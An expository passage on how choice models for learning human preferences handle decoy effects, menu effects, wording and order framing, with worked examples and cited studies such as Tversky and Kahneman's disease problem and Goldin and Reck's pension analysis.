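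## How do context-dependent choice models separate value from the effect of the menu?

Random-utility models rule out the decoy effect because they give each option the same utility and the same errors on every menu. Context-dependent choice models drop this assumption. They keep the softmax, with β set to 1, but let an option's utility depend on the menu M:

P(A from M) = exp(u(A, M)) / [exp(u(A, M)) + exp(u(B, M)) + …].

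If utilities could change arbitrarily from menu to menu, this formula would fit all possible choices, but a learner could infer nothing about one menu from answers on another. Useful models therefore limit how a menu can change utilities.

Suppose patients A and B each have a utility of 0 and the decoy, C, has a utility of −3. When C is on the menu, A's utility rises by 0.6, which we can call C's pull on A. Without C, A and B each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. With C, the exponentials of the utilities are 1.82 for A, 1 for B and 0.05 for C, so the chances become 63 percent for A, 35 percent for B and 2 percent for C.

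As in the previous section, a softmax trained only on the three-option menu fits the decoy's effect as if it were a preference, here making A worth 0.6 more than B. It then applies that difference to every other menu. If a decoy near B replaces C and raises B by 0.6, the softmax still predicts that people will choose A over B by almost two to one, but they actually favour B by that margin.

### Pulls between options

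The simplest repair is to give each option its own utility and add a pull from every other option on the menu:

u(A, M) = v(A) + (pull of B on A) + (pull of C on A) + …

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander proposed a model of this form in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019). A positive pull can produce the decoy effect, and a negative one can represent two similar options taking votes from each other. For ten options, the softmax has 9 free parameters, the model with pairwise pulls has 89, and an unrestricted model has 4,097. The researchers call their model a "context dependent random utility model", but *Choosing to Rank* (2018) points out that it isn't a random-utility model, since its utilities change with the menu.

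Seshadri and colleagues tested the new model on surveys of travel around San Francisco, with 5,029 trips to work and 3,157 shopping trips. Travellers had different transport options. The data clearly violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the model predicted choices on a held-out fifth of the trips better than the softmax or the mixed logit did.

However, travellers with different menus probably differ in other ways. Someone who could walk to work lives close to it, and may have chosen to live there because she dislikes driving. Fitting the model could then suggest that the option to walk makes the car less attractive, when people with that option already liked driving less. A kidney survey can avoid this problem by assigning menus at random.

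### Pulls between features

A pairwise pull belongs to two particular options, so it says nothing about a patient whom nobody has seen before. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the menu change how much each feature counts. In their model, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, and each weight depends on the average features of the menu:

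weights = base weights + (matrix of pulls) × (average features on the menu).

They give the example of a diner who cares more about fast service when all the restaurants are cheap and more about wine when all are expensive.

This model can reproduce the decoy example. Suppose each year of life gained is worth 0.72, and each child is worth 0.84 plus 0.4 times the average number of children on the menu. When A (three children, eight years) faces B (no children, fourteen years), the average is 1.5 children, so a child is worth 1.44 and both patients have a utility of 10.08. Adding C (three children, three years) raises the average to 2, so a child is worth 1.64. B's utility stays at 10.08, while A's rises to 10.68, which is 0.6 above B's, and C's is 7.08, which is 3 below B's. The shares for A, B and C are 63, 35 and 2 percent, as before.

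But the model depends only on averages, not on whether one patient is worse than another. With these weights, a third patient with three children and twenty years to gain would help A against B exactly as much as C does.

Tomlinson and Benson measured predictions by where the option that people chose came in the model's ranking of the menu, from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom. These are some of their results on held-out choices:

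| Data | Choices in total | Softmax | With pulls between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 276,593 | 0.386 | 0.380 |
| Alternative-fuel cars, six at a time | 4,654 | 0.294 | 0.266 |
| Which of two voting districts is more compact | 5,376 | 0.401 | 0.376 |
| Favourite of ten kinds of sushi | 5,000 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Hypothetical cars, two at a time | 2,675 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

The gain for voting districts could be due to chance (p = 0.096). In the sushi data, the pulls improved the fit by more than chance would explain, but they didn't help predict new choices. People who saw more oily sushi seemed to dislike oiliness more. For the hotels, the mixed logit did much better on this measure, at 0.320. It allows for different kinds of customers but no menu effects, and adding menu effects barely changed the figure.

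Tomlinson and Benson also found that people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on the menu had more stars. They describe such findings as correlations. An obvious alternative explanation is that people who search for luxury hotels see hotels with more stars and also expect to pay more.

### Pulls from several options at once

Some menu effects may depend on two other options together. In the compromise effect, A is in the middle only when both B and the more extreme patient G are on the menu. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that can represent such joint effects and lets researchers limit how many options each effect can involve.

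The network turns each option's features into a list of numbers. It then averages these lists over the menu and uses the average to adjust each option's list. After one round of adjustment, an option's utility can include the effects of individual options, and after two rounds it can also include the joint effects of pairs. Most neural networks for predicting choices mix together the effects of groups of every size, so removing the effects of larger groups also distorts those of smaller ones.

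The next table shows the geometric mean, over held-out choices, of the probability each model assigned to the option people chose. These models used only the names of the options, not their prices or travel times.

| Data | Softmax | Pairwise pulls | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Trips to work | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

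Pairwise effects account for most of the improvement. On the shopping-trip data, a version of the model limited to the joint effects of pairs of items fitted almost as well as one without that limit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that took the options' features as input, using 81,086 trips in London. The softmax gave the actual choices a probability of 42 percent, and DeepHalo gave them 53 percent. But RUMnet, a neural random-utility model with no menu effects, reached 51 percent. So most of DeepHalo's improvement over the softmax didn't require menu effects.

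### Menus as evidence

None of these models explains why a decoy should make another option look better. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that people can reasonably learn something from the decoy.

Suppose a participant has only a rough idea of how strong each patient's case is, but can easily see who has more children and who would gain more years. A does at least as well as C on both counts, while B does better on one and worse on the other. If C is an ordinary patient, A's better record against him is some evidence that A's case is strong. In the model, the participant makes a noisy estimate of each option's value and noisy comparisons of each feature, and then picks the option with the highest

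E[value | estimates, comparisons].

In simulated choices between gambles, simulated people who used both their estimates of each gamble's value and comparisons between the gambles won more on average than those who used only their estimates. Because the comparisons change when the menu does, the best choice can change too. If the estimates are perfectly accurate, the comparisons add no information and the model predicts no decoy effect.

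Howes and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. In one question, people chose between an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15, both worth about $10 on average, with a decoy near one of them. When Wedell moved the decoy near the other gamble, people switched to that gamble about 20 percent of the time. With three adjustable settings, the model matched the different rates of switching and of choosing decoys to within about 1.2 percentage points. It also correctly predicted no effect from a decoy that paid less than both gambles and wasn't closer to either.

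The model was too slow for value learning because some of its simulations needed billions of samples. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, trained two neural networks to imitate it. One predicts what a person would conclude from her noisy impressions, and the other how often a person with given utilities would choose each option. A learner can then search for the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. In another version, they added Tomlinson and Benson's changing weights.

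Both versions predicted held-out choices better than the softmax on all four datasets that De Peuter and colleagues tried. The combined version did best on three, and Tomlinson and Benson's model did best on the alternative-fuel cars. The cognitive model had its clearest advantage when data were scarce. With answers to only 25 questions about rental properties from each of 75 people, it predicted their other answers much better than the model with pulls between features, which had to learn the usual menu effects from scratch.

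### Trading utility against pulls

All these models split an option's utility into two parts, one from the option itself and one from the menu, but people's choices often aren't enough to determine how large each part is.

Suppose every menu has three patients. If we take 1 off A's own utility and add 0.5 to the pull of every other patient on A, nothing changes, because A always faces two others. Each row of this table gives the same shares on the menu of A, B and C:

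| A's own utility | Pull of B on A | Pull of C on A | A's total with B and C | Predicted share of A against B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 57% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 38% |

If every menu has m options, we can subtract any amount c from an option's own utility and add c/(m − 1) to the pull each other option has on it, and its total utility in the menu stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues prove that answers from menus of a single size never identify their model, however many we collect. This includes pairs, which make up most RLHF data. The softmax avoids the problem only by assuming that every pull is zero.

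Choices from menus of a second size can help identify the model. If people split evenly between A and B alone, only the first row fits. In general, Seshadri and colleagues prove that the model is identified (up to a convention about how to write it) if people choose from every menu of each of two sizes, and at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the total number of options.

But this works only if pulls add up. Suppose the researchers put a second decoy exactly like C on the menu. If pairwise pulls add up, A's advantage over B doubles to 1.2 and A gets 75 percent. In the model with pulls between features, A's advantage depends on the average number of children, which rises only from 2 to 2.25, so the advantage is 0.9 and A gets 68 percent. If people ignore the second decoy, A gets 62 percent. All three accounts fit the smaller menus perfectly. The researchers could test the menu of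 four, but they would face the same question with five. For ten patients, a learner that assumed nothing about how pulls combine would need answers on all 1,013 possible menus.

Even that wouldn't fully separate value from pulls. Suppose we add 1 to A's own utility and also add 1 to A's pull on every other patient. Whenever A is on the menu, every patient's utility rises by 1, so no choice probability changes. An even split between A and B could therefore mean that they are equally good, or that A is better by 1 and makes B look better by 1. No menu can rule out the second possibility, since people can't choose A when A isn't on it.

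Seshadri and colleagues settle this by adopting the convention that each option's effects on the others sum to zero. In our example, C would then add 0.3 to A and take 0.3 from B, instead of adding 0.6 to A. Zhang and colleagues recommend interpreting only quantities that don't depend on such conventions, such as how much C changes the gap between A and B. That change is 0.6 under any convention.

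Features might seem to solve the problem. Tomlinson and Benson show that their model can be identified even when all menus are the same size, provided that the average features vary enough between menus and the options vary enough within them. With pairs, however, this depends heavily on the assumption that each option's value is a simple weighted sum. If two patients have c₁ and c₂ children, the menu's contribution to the utility gap in our example is

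0.4 × (c₁ + c₂)/2 × (c₁ − c₂) = 0.2c₁² − 0.2c₂².

We would see the same pattern if the menu had no effect and each additional child counted for more than the last. A learner would infer a menu effect only because it assumes that every child counts equally.

Another approach is to collect different data. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) study a rule in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* that gives each option credit for its rank on each attribute, depending on how much attention people pay to that attribute. Under this rule, the decoy helps A by giving A someone to outrank. They prove that researchers can identify the attention and the rankings by showing people one attribute at a time, both for pairs of options and for single options that people can accept or decline. In the kidney survey, participants would sometimes see only the number of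 children or only the years gained. But this rule can't produce the compromise effect, so it is at best part of the explanation.

### Error, information or value

Suppose the researchers somehow know that C adds 0.6 to A's utility. They still have to decide what the 0.6 is.

The pull toward A could be an error. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson wrote that in such cases people "err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task". A learner built on this view should remove the pull and optimise the remaining utility, so it would treat A and B as equally good whether or not C is there. The best evidence for this view would be that decoys lead people to choices that are worse by their own standards, or that people take back their choice of A once they notice C's effect.

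Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, looked for the first kind of evidence. In one experiment, they analysed 42 people's choices between gambles whose average winnings differed by 0, 3, 6 or 9 points. Decoys affected choices when the difference was 0 or 3 points, but had no clear effect at 6 or 9. At 3 points, decoys sometimes led people to choose the gamble with lower average winnings, though this result depended on leaving out five people who had often chosen the decoy itself.

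This doesn't refute the view that people draw reasonable conclusions from the menu, since a rule that works well on average will sometimes lead to a worse gamble. Howes and colleagues would also expect decoys to matter less when one gamble is clearly better. On their view, the learner should optimise the value that people are trying to estimate. It might give more weight to answers from larger menus, because people have more information when they choose from them. But if the researchers invented C to make A look good, his presence isn't evidence about A, and the learner should correct for his effect on people's answers. Researchers could test this view by telling half of the participants that C is invented. If people treat the menu as evidence, the decoy effect should shrink in that half.

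The remaining possibility is that the menu changes what people value. A dinner guest may take the medium slice of cake only if there is also a large one, because she doesn't want to take the biggest. She hasn't made a mistake or learned anything about the cake. If C affects the choice between A and B in this way, the learner should optimise the utility each option has on the menu it comes from. A is then better than B when C is available, and otherwise the two are equally good.

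Oddly, this implies that a system that also chooses the menu could make A's selection more valuable by adding a decoy that nobody wants. Adding the decoy would be manipulation on the first view.

*Learning What to Want* argues that "value is contextual and labile" and proposes a way to test this against the idea that larger menus reveal a stable preference. Researchers would offer people A and B, then add C, then remove it. People who switched from B to A because C taught them something about A should keep choosing A, while people whose values depend on the menu should go back to B. The paper cites experiments and market data in which the same menu effects occurred repeatedly, which favours the second prediction.

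However, we would also expect people to return to their first answer if the decoy causes an error that disappears when the decoy is removed. The return is also only weak evidence against the model from Howes and colleagues, which describes each choice separately and doesn't include memories of earlier menus. To distinguish errors from values, researchers could show people both of their answers side by side and explain the difference. If someone wants to keep both answers and can give a reason like the dinner guest's, that is some evidence that the menu is part of what she values.

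### Better predictions with worse utilities

All three views can use the same equation, with the same 0.6, and so make identical predictions. A learner therefore can't choose between them by checking which one predicts choices best.

A model can also predict choices well when the options have no underlying value to recover. Seshadri and colleagues used their model to predict which of three nature photographs people would call the odd one out, and it easily outperformed the softmax. A beach is the odd one out among mountains but not among other beaches, so its "own utility" in this task would be meaningless, however accurate the predictions.

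De Peuter and colleagues compared predictions with a separate measure of what people thought. In the voting district data, people had judged which of two districts was more compact, and other groups had ranked six larger sets of districts. The researchers inferred a utility for each district from the paired choices and checked whether ordering the districts by utility matched the rankings. An agreement of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation.

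| Model | Error in predicting held-out choices (lower is better) | Agreement with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Pulls between features | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Cognitive model with changing weights | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The model with pulls between features predicted choices better than the cognitive model, but its utilities agreed much less with the rankings. Since every menu was a pair, some of the estimated menu effect may have been a nonlinear relation between a district's shape and its compactness, as in the example with children.

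The comparison used only six sets of rankings, and De Peuter and colleagues had to penalise large or implausible menu effects to get utilities that agreed with those rankings. The comparison also assumes that a district's compactness doesn't depend on which other districts it is shown with. That seems right for shapes, but the same assumption about kidney patients would presuppose that the menu can't be part of what people value.

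## When does averaging over wordings and orderings recover a preference?

The order in which a survey shows two patients and the words it uses to describe them can both shift the answers, even without a decoy option. A common remedy is to vary the order and wording and average the results. This works fairly well for the order of two options, because swapping them reverses the shift. Averaging over wordings is less reliable, because a second wording may not reverse the shift from the first.

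### Swapping the options

Suppose the utility gap between patients A and B is 0.5, β is 1, and coming first shifts the log-odds by 2 in a patient's favor. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 when A comes first and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 when B does. A gets 92 percent of the choices in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

As before, averaging the two log-odds gives the true gap, 0.5. Averaging the shares instead gives 55 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.21. A learner makes this mistake whenever it fits a Bradley–Terry model to shuffled pairs without a term for position. It still ranks A above B, because A is chosen more often when shown first (92 percent) than B is (82 percent), but it underestimates the gap by more than half.

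Losing the size of the gap matters when the learner compares gaps. Suppose another pair of patients has a gap of 1, but their descriptions are longer and the shift is 3. The better patient gets 98 percent of the choices when listed first and 12 percent when listed second. The average is again 55 percent, so the learner treats the two gaps as about equal even though one is twice the other.

A term for position solves this if the pull is equally strong for everyone. If half of the participants have a shift of 4 and the other half have none, A gets 81 percent of the choices in one order and 33 percent in the other, and the log-odds of these shares average 0.35 instead of 0.5. To do better, the learner needs several answers from each person or a model of how the pull varies between people.

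### When one question affects the next

Swapping A and B doesn't remove the influence of earlier questions. Suppose each participant answers twice, first with A listed first and then with B listed first. If everyone remembers their first answer and repeats it, A gets 92 percent both times. The average log-odds are then 2.5, five times the true gap, even though the survey used each order equally often. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that the order in which people see two versions of a question can affect their choices. A safer design starts half of the participants with each version and uses only their first answers.

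Questions on one topic can also affect answers to questions on another. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between ways of regulating AI. The questions came in three blocks, on the workplace, policing and warfare, and they shuffled the order of the blocks to reduce such effects.

Suppose thinking about warfare makes people more cautious. If the warfare block always came first, all the answers about the workplace would be too cautious. With shuffled blocks, about half of the workplace answers come after the warfare questions, so the average still contains about half of the effect. Using only each person's first block would remove the effect but discard two-thirds of the data.

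### One disease, two wordings

In the best-known experiment on wording, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students in this group, 72 percent chose the first programme.

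Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. Only 22 percent chose the first programme, although the outcomes were the same as in the earlier wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

If the researchers use both wordings equally often, 47 percent choose the sure programme, so the gamble has a narrow majority. If three-quarters of the questionnaires talk about saving people, about 60 percent choose the sure programme. The sure programme gains a majority once more than 56 percent of the questionnaires use that wording. A learner that pools the answers could therefore infer a preference for either programme, depending on how many copies of each version the researchers handed out.

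Adding more wordings helps only if their shifts cancel out. "200 people will survive" and "200 lives will be spared" would probably shift answers toward the sure programme about as much as the original wording does. Averaging over ten such paraphrases would give roughly 72 percent again, with a narrower confidence interval. A language model could easily generate a set like this, since close paraphrases of a sentence about survivors usually mention survivors too.

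### What a frame term adds

Instead of averaging, a learner can add a frame term, which gives each wording its own shift. In the disease problem, the log-odds of choosing the sure programme are 0.9 with the first wording and −1.3 with the second. With β set to 1, each row of this table fits both figures exactly:

| Assumption | Gap in favour of the sure programme | Shift of "saved" | Shift of "die" |
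|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" is neutral | 0.9 | 0 | −2.2 |
| "Die" is neutral | −1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| The shifts are equal and opposite | −0.2 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

More wordings don't help choose between the rows. Ten wordings provide ten log-odds, but the model then has ten shifts and a gap to estimate. Someone has to decide which wording is neutral or assume that the shifts average zero. For the order of two options, we have good reason to assume equal and opposite shifts, since we can expect first place to help either patient about equally. We have no similar reason to think that "die" shifts people's answers exactly as much as "saved" does.

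A frame term is still useful for comparing questions. Suppose that in a second disease problem, 81 percent of people choose the sure programme when the wording is "saved" and 32 percent when it is "die". If the two wordings have the same shifts as before, the gap is about 0.5 larger than in the first problem, whichever wording we call neutral. The term can therefore prevent false differences between questions that used the two wordings in different proportions. It leaves one number undetermined for the whole survey, which is how much people favour sure programmes in general.

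Tversky and Kahneman went further and explained where the shift comes from. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for less the further it is from that point. For illustration, suppose that a gain of n lives is worth √n and a loss of n lives is worth −√n. If the reference point is that everyone dies, the sure programme is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth one-third of √600, or 8.2. If the reference point is that everyone lives, the sure programme is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, or −16.3. One value function therefore produces both majorities. (The full theory also lets losses weigh more than gains and lets people misjudge probabilities.)

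A learner with this model can predict how new wordings will affect choices, but the model doesn't determine which programme to recommend. The sure programme is better if the baseline is everyone dying, and the gamble is better if the baseline is everyone living. If every life counts equally, the programmes tie, since both save 200 people on average.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe one way economists have settled such questions. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagined a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey as a guide. They proposed fitting a model with a reference point to the answers, then replacing its parameters for losses and probabilities with the ones that standard expected utility theory requires. The neutral frame in this method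 comes from a theory of how people ought to choose, not from the patient's answers.

### People who choose the same way under both frames

Goldin and Reck start from the people whose choices don't depend on the frame, so they don't have to choose a neutral frame. Suppose an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Forty percent of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65 percent allow it when they have to opt out. Each customer sees only one version, so we can't tell directly who would have chosen differently under the other.

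Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- Frame separability: what a person prefers doesn't depend on the frame.
- Frame exogeneity: the frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
- The consistency principle: someone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- Frame monotonicity: whenever the frame changes someone's choice, it changes it in the same direction.

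Under these assumptions, a customer who agrees when she has to opt in would also agree if agreeing were the default, so the 40 percent who opt in would always agree. Likewise, the 35 percent who opt out would always refuse. Of these two groups combined, 40/75, or 53 percent, prefer to agree. The remaining 25 percent of customers follow the default. If all of them would rather refuse, 40 percent of all customers prefer to agree, and if all of them would rather agree, 65 percent do. Without further assumptions, any figure in between is possible.

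Giving each version to half of the customers and averaging the results would yield 52.5 percent, very close to 53. But averaging always pulls the result towards 50 percent, because the people who follow the frame split evenly, exactly as lapses do. Goldin and Reck mention referendums as a case where this could change the outcome. Suppose a proposal needs a two-thirds majority and gets 50 percent with one wording and 80 percent with another. If half of the voters see each wording, it gets 65 percent and fails. Among the voters whom the wording doesn't affect, 50/70, or 71 percent, support it.

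In the disease problem, the same calculation implies that half of the students would choose the same programme under either wording, and that 44 percent of that half prefer the sure one. The share of all students who prefer the sure programme could be between 22 and 72 percent, a wide range because the wording changes the choice of the other half.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. A formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives the 53 percent in the data example a standard error of about 5 percentage points if 100 customers saw each version. If instead 10 percent agreed under opt-in and 95 percent under opt-out, only 15 percent of customers would be consistent, and the standard error would be about 12 points.

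### Estimating what the others prefer

People whose answers change with the framing may have different preferences from people whose answers stay the same. For example, among the people who rated harmful prompts for Ghafouri and colleagues, the less consistent half gave lower ratings.

One reason is that strong preferences are harder to sway. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.5, suppose the noise comes from stable differences between participants, so that each applies the same values in either order. With no pull towards first place, 62 percent would choose A. With a shift of 2, 18 percent choose A in both orders and 8 percent choose B in both, so about 70 percent of the consistent participants prefer A. These participants have the strongest preferences, and A's lead is larger among people with strong preferences than among those with weak ones. A learner that relied on consistent people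 would therefore overestimate A's support.

Goldin and Reck suggest correcting for differences that researchers can observe. They divide people into groups by characteristics such as education, estimate the preferences of the consistent people in each group, and assume that the inconsistent people in the group want the same things. Suppose the company's customers fall into two groups of equal size:

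| Customers | Agree under opt-in | Agree under opt-out | Consistent | Consistent customers who prefer to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More educated | 30% | 40% | 90% | 33% |
| Less educated | 50% | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| All | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |

The overall figure of 53 percent gives too much weight to the more educated group, because more of its members are consistent. Weighting the groups by their actual size gives 58 percent.

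Goldin and Reck applied these methods to pensions. In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company stopped asking new employees to opt in to its pension plan and began enrolling them unless they opted out. Participation was 49 percent among employees hired before the change and 86 percent among those hired after it. So 63 percent of employees were consistent, and 78 percent of those preferred to enrol. The next table shows how the estimates depend on our assumptions.

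| Assumptions | Inconsistent employees who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| All except frame monotonicity | 0–100% | 35–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer enrolling | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| Same preferences within groups of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Employees follow the default when they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

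The last three rows also assume everything in the second row. Groups where a larger share of employees were consistent also tended to have a larger share who preferred enrolling, which supports the third row. The main difference was between pay groups. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely than those who earned under $20,000 to be consistent, and to prefer enrolling.

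There is some evidence that these estimates reflect real reasons. Employees had to stay for two years to keep the company's contributions to their pension. In groups where many people left before then, fewer preferred to enrol, and this relationship explained over 90 percent of the variation between groups. But younger and poorer employees may also have been more tempted to spend the money now. In that case, the consistency principle would fail for some of them. Goldin and Reck's method removes only the effect of the frame that changes, so a bias that affects people under both frames remains in the estimates. A slant shared by all the wordings in a survey would remain too.

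Researchers who can run an experiment can make some people less susceptible to the frame without changing what they want, for example by giving them more time or making it easier to opt out. Suppose that in the data example a simpler form raises agreement under opt-in from 40 to 45 percent and lowers it under opt-out from 65 to 50 percent. Now 95 percent of customers are consistent, and 47 percent of them (45/95) prefer to agree, down from 53 percent. The majority reverses because three-quarters of the newly consistent customers, or 15 percent of all customers, prefer to refuse.

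### When frames push people in different directions

Frame monotonicity fails if some people do the opposite of what the frame encourages. Suppose the kidney survey shows patients side by side, and most people who respond to position favour the patient on the left, but some favour the one on the right:

| Participants | Choice with A on the left | Choice with A on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | A |
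| 25% | B | B |
| 35% | A | B |
| 30% | B | A |

A gets 45 percent when it is on the left and 40 percent when it is on the right, so B wins both times. But if the 65 percent who respond to position all prefer A, then 75 percent of participants prefer A. A majority can therefore prefer an option that doesn't win a majority under any frame the researchers tried. In this case, averaging over the two positions would give A 42.5 percent and wrongly indicate that most participants prefer B.

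Goldin and Reck prove that without monotonicity, the share of people who prefer an option can be as high as the sum of its shares under the two frames, capped at 100 percent. Here the limit is 85 percent. If each person answers only once, the data can't show how many people violate monotonicity.

Researchers can partly test monotonicity by checking whether any group moves in the opposite direction from the others. In the pension data, participation rose under automatic enrolment in every group. It is also hard to see why someone would enrol only if she had to fill in a form. It's easier to imagine people reacting against the wording of a moral question, for instance if they feel manipulated by a dramatic description of a dying patient.

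### Keeping only choices that never conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a more cautious rule that doesn't try to estimate hidden preferences. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. If her choices conflict, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

Suppose a participant treats each dependent child as worth between 1.5 and 2.5 extra years of life, depending on the wording. Patient A, with three children and eight years to gain, then counts as having between 12.5 and 15.5 years to gain. A childless patient with twelve years to gain ranks below A under every wording. Patient B, with no children and fourteen years to gain, remains unranked against A because the order depends on the wording. Using the average weight of 2 per child would make A and B exactly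 equal, which is a much stronger conclusion than leaving them unranked.

This rule never leads to a cycle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. If the participant had to choose from all three, the presence of A would rule out B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A. That would leave her no option, but she has to choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

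The drawback is that each new wording can create a conflict but can't resolve one, so with enough wordings, including misleading ones, there might be few rankings left. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow researchers to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative circumstances, but want them to state and justify their reasons. In the disease problem, a researcher who excluded choices made under one of the two accurate descriptions would have to explain why that description is misleading.

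The rule is also hard to apply to most surveys because, as Goldin and Reck note, researchers usually see each person's choice under only one frame, so they don't know whose choices conflict. When people's choices do conflict, the rule gives no guidance, but a system acting for them may still have to make a choice. It could ask the person again or choose either option, but the person's answer may depend on how the system asks.

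### Is there a preference behind the frames?

In their estimates for inconsistent people, Goldin and Reck assume that each person has a preference that the frame conceals. Infante and colleagues argue that economists have no good reason to assume this. They call the attempt to recover such preferences "preference purification" and say it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

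One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others first received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back, and their median valuation was $7.12. Infante and colleagues accept that this difference seems irrational, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. We have no more evidence that the midpoint, $5.12, is what the mug is worth to a typical student than we have for either median.

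A defender could reply that the true value is whatever the students would say if they could reason perfectly. Infante and colleagues respond with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and picks cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control, so he knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be. They ask whether he would pick the same food regardless of the display.

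SuperReasoner would choose the same food however the options were arranged if there were a correct way to weigh pleasure against health. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that perfect reasoning must produce one. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he makes no mistake by taking whatever is in front. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, he might have to make one up, and it would hardly have been Joe's preference all along.

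Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that framing sometimes causes mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs and someone picks the more expensive one, they call it a mistake because price ranks the options objectively. Defenders of purification reply that correcting people's mistakes doesn't commit them to believing in an inner rational agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman is among those the three criticise, though in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach.

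The critique applies to some of the pension figures more than others. Goldin and Reck themselves say that if inconsistent people have no relevant preferences, researchers should estimate only the preferences of consistent people. In that case, the estimate that 78 percent of consistent employees prefer to enrol would still hold, but the estimates of 71 and 56 percent for inconsistent employees would not describe real preferences. The pension data can't show whether inconsistent employees have preferences, because nobody can observe which employees were inconsistent. An experiment that gave people more time or simpler forms would be more informative. If most of them then made the same choice under both frames, it would be reasonable to say that the frame had concealed a preference. If their choices still followed the frame, Infante and colleagues' view would be more plausible.

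### Wording and order in moral judgment

Both views predict that framing should have little effect on people with carefully considered, settled opinions. Moral judgments are a good test, since many people consider their moral views firmer than their views on coffee mugs. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) note in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that the influence of words such as "saved" and "lost" has led some to question whether moral judgments are reliable at all.

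The language a question is asked in can affect people's answers even when its content doesn't change. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples with 9,672 people who read moral dilemmas in their native language or a foreign one. People reading in a foreign language were more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of a greater number, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. This is a shift of roughly 0.4 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 60 to 40. The difference between the wordings of the disease problem was much larger, at 2.2.

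The effect was larger, at 0.32 standard deviations, for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect for everyday moral judgments. For dilemmas with less direct harm, the effect was 0.27 when people answered on a scale with several points and only 0.05 when they answered yes or no. So an influence may show up in ratings but not in choices.

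Here, too, it is unclear which frame is neutral. A foreign language might help people by making the dilemma less upsetting, or it might keep them from fully imagining pushing someone. If a value learner pooled answers from people reading in their native language and people reading in a foreign one, the result would be a compromise that depends on the proportion of each.

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from order effects by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral cases in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as anyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Because this effect carries over from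 one question to later ones, swapping the options within each question would not have removed it. So even if a survey ends by asking for general principles, in the hope that they are more stable than judgments about cases, the principles a learner gets could depend on which case came first.

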